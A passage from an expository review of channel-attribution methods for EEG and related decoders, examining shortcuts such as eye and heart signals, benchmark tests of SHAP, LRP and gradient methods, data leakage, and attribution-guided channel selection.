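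They justify the temporal description partly by treating F7 and F8 as relevant to the temporal lobe, which is defensible because these electrodes sit near the boundary between the frontal and temporal lobes. But in their analysis of depression, they treat the same two electrodes as frontal and take a high attribution at F8 as support for a link with the frontal lobe. If researchers can count an electrode as evidence for either lobe depending on what they expect to find, its attribution can't help decide between the two.

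Some channels have no lobe beneath them. One is A2, an electrode at the right ear. For normal recordings, five of the six attribution methods placed A2 among the five most important channels for the model EEGPT. It may pick up activity from the nearby temporal lobe, but also from muscles or the heart.

### Signals from outside the brain

Eyes, muscles and the heart produce voltages that reach the scalp. The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back, so each eye movement changes the voltage at nearby electrodes. In the forward model these signals belong to ε, but they can depend on the task. For example, people may look towards a target, clench their jaws when they concentrate or move a thumb to give an answer. Activation patterns don't filter out these signals, because they show where a signal appears on the head, whether or not it came from the brain.

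In healthy people, Ma and Wang found high attribution spread widely over the head for the gamma band (above 30 cycles per second). They caution that this probably includes muscle tension in the temples and forehead and tiny eye movements. In patients with depression, they found high attribution for slow activity at the front and sides of the head, which they interpret as agreeing with known signs of depression. But blinks and slow eye movements also produce slow signals at the front of the head, so the map fits both explanations.

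### Relevance maps of a foundation model

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in the maps of LaBraM, a 5.8-million-parameter foundation model trained on 2,500 hours of EEG. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, and researchers use the name for models that get answers from an unintended clue.

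For attribution, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, until every channel has a signed score at every time point. They added up the scores over time and over all test recordings to get one value per channel. In the main experiments, they trained LaBraM in three ways, five times each: adapting the whole model to the task, adapting only its final part, or starting from random weights.

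#### Heartbeats as a known answer

To check the method, they trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats from EEG alone. The heart's electrical signal is strongest at the electrodes closest to it, so they knew roughly what the map should look like. The model reached a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so always choosing the more common answer doesn't raise it. In all five runs, the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart in this cap.

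The map identified the correct channel, Iz, but a channel doesn't identify a brain region. Iz is low on the back of the head, next to the occipital electrodes, so a researcher who didn't know what the model was detecting could easily have attributed its predictions to the visual cortex. The test was also easy because it had a single strong signal with an obvious best electrode. The map could still be wrong when a decoder combines weak signals from many channels.

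#### Left and right hands, or left and right eyes

In the second task, LaBraM classified whether people were closing, or imagining closing, their left or right fist. The recordings came from 106 people, with different people used for training and testing. Only two of the five runs that adapted the whole model reached balanced accuracies above 70 percent. The other three, and all the runs with the other two training methods, mostly scored close to chance.

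The maps of the unsuccessful runs highlighted electrodes around the eyes. A marker on the left or right of the screen had shown people which hand to use, so they may have looked towards it. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues conclude that these models probably used eye movements as a shortcut that failed on new people. A statistical test over all 15 runs found that eleven electrodes had significantly more relevance than the rest, and seven of those were near the eyes.

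The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When people look left, the voltage changes in opposite directions on the two sides of the face, and this pattern is the same for everyone. A decoder that had learned the pattern should have done better than chance on new people, provided they also looked at the marker. The unsuccessful models may instead have memorised peculiarities of the training participants' eye signals. The map shows that the models relied on these electrodes, but not which feature of the signal they used.

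The map for the two successful runs was different, with high relevance at electrodes towards the sides of the head. This looks more like a motor signal, which should differ between left and right. But the most important electrodes were further out than the hand area of the motor cortex, and closer to areas that earlier research links with eye and face movements. Even the successful models may therefore have relied on eye movements, or on the brain activity that controls them.

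To test this, the researchers trained new models with and without ten of these outer electrodes, 20 times each:

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only the ten outer electrodes | 63.5% |
| All except the ten outer electrodes | 58.4% |

The decoder performed almost as well with ten electrodes as with the full set, and removing those ten significantly reduced accuracy. These results are much better evidence than the map alone that the outer electrodes carry useful information. Removing ten other electrodes for comparison would make the evidence stronger, since losing any ten might reduce accuracy somewhat.

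The paper calls these ten the "facial motor cortex" electrodes, but the experiment can't confirm that their signals come from there. Chewing muscles lie under some of them, and voltages from the eyes spread to the sides of the head. Models trained on these electrodes could be using signals from the motor cortex, muscles, eyes or a mixture. Recording eye movements separately and checking whether they predict the left and right trials equally well would help tell these sources apart.

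#### Maps with reversed signs

The same map often appeared with all its signs reversed in another run of the same task, even for heartbeats, where the maps were otherwise identical. The researchers therefore interpret the size of the relevance and ignore its sign.

They do not explain the reversals, but the way they combined the scores is a likely reason. The scores for a single recording add up to approximately the model's output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, so summing them over both classes cancels much of the relevance. The sign of what is left may then depend on which class the model slightly favours in a given run. If so, a red or blue area on these maps does not mean that activity there supports a particular class, and averaging maps from several runs could hide an important channel.

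The combined maps still contained useful information about the model. In the best left-right run, the researchers replaced channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the output moved towards the other answer. Replacing channels in the combined map's order moved the output 7.6 times as far as replacing them in random order. Ranking the channels separately for each recording moved it 15.5 times as far as random order, so using one map for all recordings lost about half the effect.

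#### An ambiguous map of arousal

The most speculative result concerns emotional arousal, or how excited people felt. Participants explored virtual reality scenes and continuously rated their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad. LaBraM predicted whether a person's arousal was above or below their own median with a balanced accuracy of about 55 percent, and an established linear method did equally well.

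Across the runs, relevance was high at P6, on the right towards the back of the head, and at a group of central electrodes around Cz. Earlier studies had linked the area around P6 with arousal. The central electrodes lie over areas involved in movement, and the researchers offer two explanations for their high relevance. The model may have detected the thumb movements people used to give their ratings, or arousal may put the brain in a particular state of readiness to move.

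They lean towards the second explanation because the central group did not appear when the model predicted valence (how pleasant the experience was), which people rated with the same thumb. The comparison is sensible but does not rule out thumb movements, because people may have moved the thumb at different times or in a different direction to report changes in arousal. The touchpad data could show whether the central relevance disappears when the thumb is still.

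All 15 runs also used the same eight test participants, so the map's consistency across runs shows that it is stable under retraining, but not that it holds for other people. Fifteen electrodes had significantly more relevance than the rest, including several at the sides of the head that the central explanation does not cover.

The valence map was even harder to interpret. It was consistent between runs, but most of its important electrodes did not match earlier findings and were close to face and neck muscles. The researchers drew no conclusion from it and described arousal readiness only as a hypothesis for future work.

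### Two heart channels in an epilepsy classifier

In the LaBraM study, the researchers had to infer from EEG maps that signals from outside the brain might be involved. In *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs*, Plabon, Mukit and colleagues (2026) explicitly included such signals in their classifiers' input. They used 2,514 four-second recordings of the abnormal discharges that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. Experts had labelled each discharge by where it appeared on the scalp: frontal, temporal, occipital, centro-parietal or generalised. The classifiers predicted this label from 26 measures of each channel's signal, such as its size and its power in different frequency bands.

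With 19 EEG channels, the decision-tree method CatBoost predicted 86.9 percent of the test recordings correctly. Adding two electrocardiogram (ECG) channels, which recorded the heart from the right and left arms, raised this to 93.25 percent, or 16 more correct predictions out of 252. The two ECG channels received 30.9 percent of the total absolute SHAP attribution, compared with 9.5 percent if all 21 channels had received equal shares.

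An electrode on the arm can't show where on the scalp a discharge appears. It more likely helped the classifier recognise patients. The 52 patients had an average of about 48 recordings each, and the researchers divided recordings rather than patients between training and testing. Heartbeat shape differs from person to person, so the classifier could use it to identify a patient and predict the label that patient's discharges usually have. The heart signal also changes between sleep and waking, and this change may be related to the type of discharge.

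Plabon and colleagues list patient identity, sleep, movement and recording conditions as possible explanations for their results. They state that the results do not establish a location in the brain or a useful heart marker, or show that the classifier would work on new patients. They also warn against treating the labels as locations, since a discharge that appears at the temporal electrodes need not start in the temporal lobe. They did not test whether the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

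The attribution depended heavily on the classifier. With four shoulder muscle channels and four more head electrodes added, the heart channels received 31 percent of the attribution in XGBoost, another decision-tree method, but less than 7 percent in a linear classifier, where the shoulder muscle channels received 21 percent. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, at about 90 percent.

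The heart channels stand out because nobody expects them to locate a discharge. EEG channels can also identify people, for instance through the strength of their alpha rhythm or the thickness of their skull, and a classifier would score better by using these traits under the same division of recordings. Part of the attribution at F8 or Fz could therefore have the same origin as the attribution at the arms, but on a map of the head it would look like a finding about the frontal lobe.

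## Tests of attribution maps against known answers and against each other

The heart channels in the epilepsy classifier's attribution map were an unusually clear warning. Most mistakes are harder to notice because nobody knows which channels a real decoder should use. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on cases where they know part of the answer, or check how a map changes when they alter the decoder, the data or the method.

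| Test | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known signal in simulated recordings | The method can find signals of that kind | Real signals may be harder to find |
| Randomise the network's weights or the labels | The map depends on what the network learned | The map may describe the network inaccurately |
| Delete the inputs with the highest attribution | The output depends on those inputs | Those inputs may carry no information about the target |
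| Apply several methods to one decoder | The ranking does not hinge on the choice among these methods | The methods may share an error |
| Retrain the decoder and repeat the attribution | The ranking does not hinge on chance in training | Every run may rely on the same artifact |

### Signals planted in simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, tested twelve attribution methods on simulated recordings. They placed an artificial signal at a chosen point in a model of the head, calculated the voltages it would produce at 62 electrodes, and added noise from other points in the brain. A convolutional network then learned three tasks. The timing task was to distinguish brief voltage peaks that differed in timing, direction or source. The frequency task used bursts in four frequency bands. In the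 location task, the signals differed only in whether they came from the left or right half of the brain.

For timing and frequency, a map's score was the share of its attribution that fell on the planted signal. DeepLIFT scored highest, closely followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. In the location task, the planted signal reached every electrode, so the score measured how closely the map resembled the signal's voltage pattern across the scalp. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM scored highest there. DeepLIFT also scored well, but lower than those two.

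Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the result to the size of the input. As noise increased, its maps diverged from the scalp pattern faster than those of other methods. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also warn that it cannot rank channels if the network mixes them in an early layer, as many EEG decoders do, because the later layers no longer contain separate channels.

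These results support DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's rules, but only indirectly, because the study used a single all-zero reference instead of a background set.

The location task was also easier than a real recording in one respect, because every simulated source pointed straight at the scalp. The strongest voltages from such a source appear close to it, whereas those from a source in the wall of a fold can be farther away. A high score therefore means that a map resembles the signal's scalp pattern, and finding the tissue that produced the signal is a further step. A decoder may also need only a few of the electrodes that pick up the signal, and an accurate map of that decoder would lose points for leaving out the others.

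Shama and colleagues later tested DeepSHAP itself, using real training samples as references. In the simulations described earlier, it identified the correct frequency band in at least 99.8 percent of cases. To recover the source, they mapped the attributions onto locations in the brain and checked whether the mapped attributions pointed to the correct region out of five. DeepSHAP was correct in 60 to 64 percent of cases and integrated gradients in 65 to 69 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. DeepSHAP was the least accurate method in every network, but the differences were no larger than the variation between test folds.

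These percentages may depend little on the decoder. Each recording's source was chosen at random, independently of its class. The conversion multiplies the estimated strength of activity at each location by a factor derived from the attributions, so a location with strong activity tends to receive a high value whatever the decoder uses. Running source estimation alone on the same recordings would show how much the attributions add.

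In a test on real seizures, the region with the highest attribution matched the clinical notes about half the time. Seizures began at the right rear of the head in 45 of the 124 patients, so always naming that region would be right 36 percent of the time. This is a stricter baseline than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five regions.

### Randomised weights and labels

A map can match a planted signal without describing the network. A method that mostly traces the strong parts of its input will find any signal that stands out in the recording, whichever network it is applied to. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore recomputed the maps after randomising the network's weights and, separately, the labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so its map should differ from the trained network's.

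For seven of the twelve methods, the maps stayed too similar:

| Methods | Match with the planted scalp pattern | Change after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Highest | Clear |
| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, input × gradient | High | Clear |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Among the lowest | Mostly clear |
| Score-CAM | Highest | Too small |
| Saliency, FullGrad, LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ | High | Too small |
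| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Among the lowest | Too small |

Saliency, which is the plain gradient, was also the most common method in the 33 EEG studies they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of gradient to map covert speech. The test means that a sensible-looking gradient map is weak evidence that a network has learned the task, but it does not show that the covert speech map is wrong.

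This randomisation test can rule a method out, but a method that passes still needs other evidence that its maps are accurate. A program that coloured electrodes at random would pass, because it would produce a different map each time.

### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests work on real recordings because they measure only whether a map predicts how the decoder's output changes when its input is changed. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, ran two such tests on seven methods. They used two networks, EEGNet and the seven-layer InterpretableCNN, and about 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets, which covered imagined movement, responses to feedback about errors, and drowsiness during simulated driving.

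The sensitivity test set a short stretch of one channel to zero and measured how much the output changed, repeating this 100 times at random places in each recording. If the map is accurate, these changes should correlate with the total attribution of each zeroed stretch. The deletion test removed data in order of attribution, highest first, and measured how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. Maps filled with random numbers served as a baseline.

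Input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation beat the random maps. Their median correlations in the sensitivity test ranged from 0.4 to 1 across conditions, and removing less than a tenth of the data brought the probability below 0.2. Saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random, with median correlations near zero.

Part of this result follows from the design of the tests. In a linear decoder, setting an input x with weight w to zero changes the output by exactly wx. The four successful methods all assign wx to that input, so they get a perfect score. Saliency ignores x and assigns the absolute value of w. Cui and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The tests also use zero to stand for missing data, which favours methods with a zero baseline. DeepSHAP with a background of real recordings might score lower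 only because it compares the trial with those recordings instead of with zero.

Deletion tests also favour maps that give weight to suppressor variables. In the earlier example with correlated noise, setting the suppressor, channel 2, to zero changes the output by 0.61 on the trial with readings of 1.5 and 0.6. A map that assigns −0.61 to channel 2 therefore passes the test, and a map that assigns it zero fails, even though the channel carries no task information.

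The quality of the maps varied considerably between recordings, even for the four better methods. Cui and colleagues show one recording for which the two networks produced similar maps. For EEGNet, the correlations in the sensitivity test were 0.74 to 0.89, and deleting the highlighted 7 percent of the data lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0. For InterpretableCNN, the correlations were 0.09 to 0.59. Deleting its top channel, CP3, raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98, so the channel had counted against the prediction, even though the map marked it as supporting evidence.

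They recommend starting with one of the four better methods, then smoothing the map and hiding its low values to make patterns easier to see. They say each map should appear with its test results, and readers should disregard maps that score badly. They also advise against removing every artifact before training. Removing eye blinks lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points for one driver, because frequent blinks are a sign of being awake. Keeping some artifacts is sensible for a drowsiness detector, but it makes the map even less useful for locating brain activity.

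Ma and Wang have since applied deletion tests to foundation models. They flattened one channel at a time and compared each channel's effect on the output with its attribution. For the model CBraMod and recordings of healthy people, the attributions from five methods, including KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with these effects. Grad-CAM's attributions correlated at −0.34, which Ma and Wang explain by the method's origin in image networks.

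For another model, EEGMamba, and the same class of recordings, integrated gradients ranked F7, Fp1, Fp2, T3 and T4 highest, while occlusion, which measures the effect of hiding parts of the input, ranked C4, F8, O1, O2 and Pz highest. The lists share no channels, and a reader would draw quite different conclusions from them. Ma and Wang recommend the method that best predicts the effect of flattening a channel. Here that was occlusion, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.53. But the test favours occlusion, which works in nearly the same way.

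For two other models, LaBraM and BIOT, most of the correlations on a large set of hospital recordings were not statistically significant. Ma and Wang suggest that these models may have learned the task less well. Another possible reason is redundancy between channels. If a neighbouring electrode supplies the same information, flattening one channel has little effect, and ranking channels by such small effects gives mostly noise.

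### Hidden shapes and edge detectors

In *XAI-TRIS*, the question was whether methods find the inputs that are related to the target, which deletion tests cannot settle. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Because they had placed the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels mattered. The networks had to solve one of four problems:

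- **Linear:** a T in one corner or an L in another, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving:** a T or an L at any position and rotation.
- **Combination:** both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

They trained two neural networks, one of them convolutional, on every problem, and a linear model on the linear problem only. They applied 16 attribution methods to images that the models classified correctly. For comparison, they used four maps that do not depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself and the outputs of two standard edge detectors.

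No method was best throughout, and popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors. Performance usually fell when the background noise was smoothed. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so pixels outside a shape become suppressors. With smooth backgrounds, one of the edge detectors beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and combination problems, although it had no access to the network.

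Edge detectors succeeded partly because the shapes were easy to see, especially in the moving problem, where Clark and colleagues had made them stand out strongly so that the networks could learn the task. EEG and fNIRS signals have no outlines on the scalp, so this success does not extend to them, but the reason for using a simple baseline still applies. An EEG study could compare its attribution map with a map of each channel's signal strength. If the two look alike, the pattern may come from the recordings, and the decoder may have contributed little to it.

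The effect of shared noise probably applies to EEG and fNIRS too, since neighbouring EEG electrodes always share noise and fNIRS channels share changes in scalp blood flow. The combination problem resembles the earlier example of two brain regions that are synchronised only during a task. The size of the effect is unknown, because the number of inputs, the strength of the signal and the networks all differ.

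Networks with similarly high accuracy also produced very different maps for the same images, highlighting different parts of both the shapes and the background. High accuracy therefore did not guarantee a good map, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a single decoder.

### Five methods on one depression classifier

When the right answer is unknown, researchers often apply several attribution methods and check whether they agree. Šarčević and Frid (2026) did this in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network, to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people using 19 EEG channels. They divided the data into five folds, keeping each person's recordings in the same fold, and the average accuracy was 91 percent.

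They ranked the channels with DeepSHAP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and permutation importance, which shuffles one channel between recordings and measures the effect on the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of channels, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none.

| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, of 171 |
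|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | about 165 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | about 162 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | about 160 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 | about 116 to 123 |

DeepSHAP's ranking clearly differs from the others, though it overlaps with them more than expected by chance. The highest value in the table, between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, probably partly reflects how similar their calculations are. Grad-CAM does not give precise scores for electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with input × gradient, which probably supplied the channel ranking. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also multiplies each input by a gradient, averaged along the path from zero, so the two rankings should usually agree.

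They attribute DeepSHAP's different results to its Shapley-based approach, but the baselines and possibly the recordings also differed. DeepSHAP used 40 training recordings as its background, while integrated gradients used a baseline of zero. The integrated gradients analysis covered only correctly classified recordings from depressed or healthy people, and they describe no such restriction for DeepSHAP. The baseline may not be the main reason, because integrated gradients gave similar rankings when they changed it. Running both methods on the same recordings with the same 40 references would show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

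The gap may also look larger because DeepSHAP gave the channels similar values. When values are nearly equal, small differences can rearrange a ranking without changing the map much. DeepSHAP's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a single channel has everything, was the lowest of the five methods at 0.185. This makes its distribution the least concentrated, although the paper describes it as the most concentrated. DeepSHAP's top five channels, T4, T6, O2, F4 and Fz, also lead the paper's combined ranking of all the methods.

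Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and permutation importance produced nearly the same order, so the combined ranking counts nearly the same result three times and should not be treated as a combination of five independent results.

### Why agreement can mislead

For linear decoders, many attribution methods necessarily give the same result. On the same trial of the example with correlated noise, input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, exact SHAP and occlusion with zeros all give 1.5 and −0.61 when the baseline is zero. All six assign substantial attribution to a channel unrelated to the target, and adding more methods of this kind would not reveal the problem.

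Methods can also agree because they all accurately describe a decoder that relies on a confound. In the depression study, the male patients averaged 45 years old and the male controls 36. EEG changes with age, so a network could gain some accuracy by recognising older men. Every accurate method would then highlight channels that reflect age, and their agreement would look like evidence that those channels reflect depression.

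*Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) checks for this problem. For each of the 15 features with the highest SHAP values, it reports the correlation with age and how well the feature distinguishes recording systems among healthy people. A feature that correlates strongly with age or distinguishes the systems well may have a high SHAP value for reasons other than the disorder. This check needs information about the people and equipment, which comparing attribution methods cannot provide.

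Checking maps against earlier neuroscience has a similar weakness. Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance*, measured, for three decoders, how far the top 21 channels were from 21 channels near the motor cortex. The most accurate decoder, which compares how channels vary together and does not use deep learning, had the closest match. They take this as a sign that more accurate decoders tend to produce more plausible maps.

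But the comparison used only the 14 of 109 participants on whom that decoder did well, which gave it an advantage in accuracy. Its channels were ranked by removing electrodes one at a time, while those of the two deep networks were ranked with Grad-CAM, so the distances reflect the attribution method as well as the decoder. The choice of expected channels is also an assumption, so a decoder that found a real but unexpected signal would score worse than one that relied on muscle activity near the expected electrodes.

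Their retraining experiment is more informative. The three decoders averaged 65 to 70 percent accuracy with only the 21 motor channels, and 62 to 69 percent with only the 21 highest-ranking channels. Each decoder did slightly better with the motor channels, so the highest-ranking channels were not the best set of 21 for any of them, even though the rankings came from the decoders themselves.

### Retraining and new background sets

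Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so networks from two runs can rely on different channels. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* concludes that researchers looking for new biomarkers should combine maps from many folds, starting weights or network designs. This is good advice if they also report how much the maps vary. If half the networks rely on the left side of the head and half on the right, the average map shows both sides and so describes none of the networks. Signed maps can also cancel when averaged, as the reversed LaBraM maps would.

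Šarčević and Frid report a coefficient of variation between folds of 0.55 to 0.58 for all five methods, meaning the standard deviation was more than half the mean. They emphasise that the values were similar across methods, but the values were also large. Some of the variation may come from attributions rising or falling together across all channels between folds, which would leave the channel ranking unchanged.

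A ranking can also be stable overall but unstable among similar features. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured this for models that detect attacks on computer networks. Across five folds, SHAP rankings of all the features had average rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, depending on the dataset. Within a small group of related features, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66, because similar features swapped places. Neighbouring electrodes are also similar features, so an EEG study might find that channels at the back of the head rank highest in every fold while the top electrode changes. The study should then report the area rather than the electrode.

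Cross-validation training sets also overlap. With five folds, any two share three quarters of their data, so their maps will resemble each other more than maps from separate groups of people. Repeating training with new random seeds changes even less. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* notes that its accuracy tests across seeds measure variation between repetitions, not between patients, because every seed uses the same patients. The same limit applies to comparing maps across seeds.

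High stability scores can be easy to obtain. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) applied integrated gradients to EEG and scored the stability of the attributions, with 1 as the most stable. The scores were above 0.99 when noise was added to the recording, about 0.975 from one moment to the next, and about 0.93 between stages of training. These checks are useful for a device that has to work with noisy electrodes, but a method that highlighted the same channel for every recording and every network would also be perfectly stable. In addition, stages of a single training run have far more in common than separate runs.

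SHAP maps also vary with the choice of background samples. For a linear decoder, a channel's SHAP value depends on the average of the background set. The average of 40 independent samples typically differs from the true average by about 16 percent of the channel's standard deviation. This error can noticeably change the map of a single trial, but it would change an average of absolute values over many trials by only about 1 percent. Nonlinear networks can be more sensitive to the choice of background, because it also determines which combinations of inputs the network processes.

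*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) sets out a way to separate these causes, using tabular data and several kinds of model. It explains the same model with five different background sets of 100 samples, so any change in the SHAP values comes from the explainer, and compares this variation with the variation between trained models. The separation is incomplete because KernelSHAP also picks groups of features at random, and the setting meant to control that choice had no effect when the number of groups was limited. The paper therefore does not attribute all the remaining variation to the background.

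The choice of backgrounds matters as well as the number. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares an all-zero background with the average training sample, using one sample in each case to save time. These two backgrounds would differ little for EEG, because the average sample is close to a flat line. *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (2026) instead takes one EEG segment from each person in the training group, which prevents people with long recordings from dominating the background. It also explains only recordings from people outside that group, and treats the stability of the rankings as a description of the models and not as further evidence that they predict well.

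### Differences between people

A map that is stable for a group may still fit few of its members. Colafiglio, Lombardi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Evaluation of Emotion Recognition with Low-Cost EEG*, compared the SHAP values of 30 people who watched music videos while wearing a four-electrode headband. They trained classifiers on 29 people at a time and tested them on the remaining person, recognising four emotional states with about 70 percent accuracy. The correlations between each pair of people's SHAP values clustered near zero for all four emotions.

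Colafiglio and colleagues conclude that the EEG features behind the predictions differ substantially between people, perhaps because people differ in physiology or in how they experience emotion. They recommend decoders that adapt to the individual. Some of the variation could come from each person having a different classifier, although any two classifiers shared 28 of their 29 training participants.

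Another possible explanation is that SHAP values also reflect how a person differs from the background set. One person may have unusually strong alpha waves, and another may have a loose electrode. We wouldn't expect these differences to match between people. If the study averaged signed values and these differences were larger than the effect of the emotion, the correlations would be close to zero even if emotion changed everyone's EEG in the same way.

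To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers could subtract each person's average SHAP values in other emotional states from those in the state of interest. With a linear classifier, this removes constant differences between the person and the group and leaves the part that changes with emotion. They could also apply a single classifier to several new people, so that differences between classifiers could not affect the correlations. If the correlations stayed near zero, the case for personal decoders would be much stronger.

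## Using channel attributions, and what a localisation claim needs

An engineer who wants a hearing aid to work with eight electrodes instead of 64 needs to know which eight to keep, but not which brain tissue they pick up. Attribution maps can therefore help choose channels without any localisation. The engineer ranks the channels, trains a new decoder on the best ones and measures its accuracy on new recordings. If the decoder works, the ranking was useful for choosing channels, even if it reveals nothing about the brain.

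### Fewer electrodes for a hearing aid

Salmi, Lu and Chen (2025), in *SHAP-AAD*, tried this for auditory attention detection, which uses EEG to work out which of two competing speakers a person is listening to. They used 64-channel recordings from 18 people, who each completed sixty 50-second trials. They cut the trials into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and analysed each person separately:

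1. They calculated the power of each electrode's alpha waves (here 8 to 14 cycles per second) in each window.
2. They placed these values at the electrodes' positions in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and interpolated the pixels in between.
3. A small convolutional network learned to tell from the image whether the person was attending to the left or the right.
4. DeepSHAP, with 200 training images as the background set, gave every pixel a SHAP value for 100 test images in each of ten folds. Salmi and colleagues averaged the absolute values and matched the important pixels to electrodes.
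5. A second network learned the same task from the raw signals of the top-ranked electrodes.

| Electrodes | Mean accuracy of the second network |
|---|---|
| 64 | 81.06% |
| 48 | 79.27% |
| 32 | 79.21% |
| 16 | 76.36% |
| 8 | 72.53% |

Halving the number of electrodes to 32 lowered performance by less than two percentage points. But Salmi and colleagues did not test 32 electrodes chosen at random or spaced evenly over the head. Neighbouring electrodes share so much of their signal that many other sets of 32 might do as well, so the result doesn't show that the set selected with DeepSHAP was particularly good.

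In the published ranking for one person, Fp2, P8, P7 and FC2 come first. The ranking also looks odd because Fp1, F7 and some others have SHAP values of zero, and an average of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero. The way the images were made could explain this. Fp1 and F7 are near the edge of the cap, and common programs for cubic interpolation fill only the area enclosed by the outermost electrodes. A pixel just outside that area would have the same value in every image, so DeepSHAP would give it zero however informative the electrode was.

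### Test data in the ranking

Salmi and colleagues calculated the SHAP values on test images, so the channel ranking may have inflated the later accuracy. Calculating SHAP values doesn't use the correct answers, so explaining test images with a network that never trained on them reveals little about those answers. Averaging over the ten folds is riskier. A window that is in the test set for one fold is in the training set, with its correct answer, for about eight of the others. The averaged ranking therefore depends on the answers for every window, including those later used to test the second network. The effect is probably small when choosing 32 of 64 channels, and ranking the channels separately within each fold's training data would remove it.

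The number of test images is also puzzling. Each trial yields nine windows, so each person has 540. One person's test set is a tenth of those, or 54, so it can't supply 100 images. The published accuracies fit this count. For example, 98.15 percent is 530 out of 540.

*NEUROTOKEN* (2026), a paper on a newer attention decoder, reports a more direct leak in the published code for DARNET, an earlier one. According to the paper, the code fitted DARNET's spatial filters to all eight of a person's trials, using the correct answers, before it separated training data from test data.

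The random split of overlapping windows is a bigger problem for SHAP-AAD than the ranking is. About 92 percent of the test windows share half their samples with at least one training window. Nearly all the others come from a trial that also supplied training windows, so a network could learn to recognise the trial and predict its label from that.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* that a decoder can score well without any brain signal. They recorded EEG from ten watermelons and labelled the recordings as if each watermelon had taken part in a listening experiment with eight trials. A simple network decoded the labelled direction of attention with 82.74 percent accuracy when they split the samples at random, but with 49.97 percent accuracy, which is chance level, when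 they held out whole trials. The network had learned to recognise each stretch of recording, because samples recorded close together resemble each other even without a brain.

Sixty short trials should be harder to recognise than eight long ones, but when Xu and colleagues divided the watermelon recordings into 40 blocks, a network still identified the right block 97 percent of the time. The 79 percent accuracy that *SHAP-AAD* reports with 32 electrodes might therefore come partly from recognising trials. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) reports that networks that classify the attended side directly from EEG drop to near chance when the training and test data come from different trials. Repeating the channel selection with whole trials held out would show whether the selection helps to detect attention.

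### Twenty channels for imagined movement

Vishnupriya, Robinson and Reddy (2023), in *EEG Channel Selection Method for Subject-Independent Motor Imagery Classification*, used a stricter split. Their network distinguished imagined movements of the left and right hand in 54 people, and they tested it each time on a person whose data it had not trained on. They ranked the 62 channels with DeepSHAP, using 100 random training trials as the background, and retrained the network on several smaller sets:

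| Channels | Mean accuracy in new people |
|---|---|
| All 62 | 84.46% |
| Top 20 by DeepSHAP | 84.07% |
| Top 20 by layer-wise relevance propagation | 83.19% |
| 20 channels near the motor cortex | 81.72% |

This is better evidence for selecting channels by SHAP, because it includes a reasonable alternative of the same size. The SHAP channels beat the motor channels by 2.35 points, but the paper only reports significance tests comparing the selected sets with all 62 channels. The study also doesn't compare against random sets of 20 channels or state which trials the SHAP values came from.

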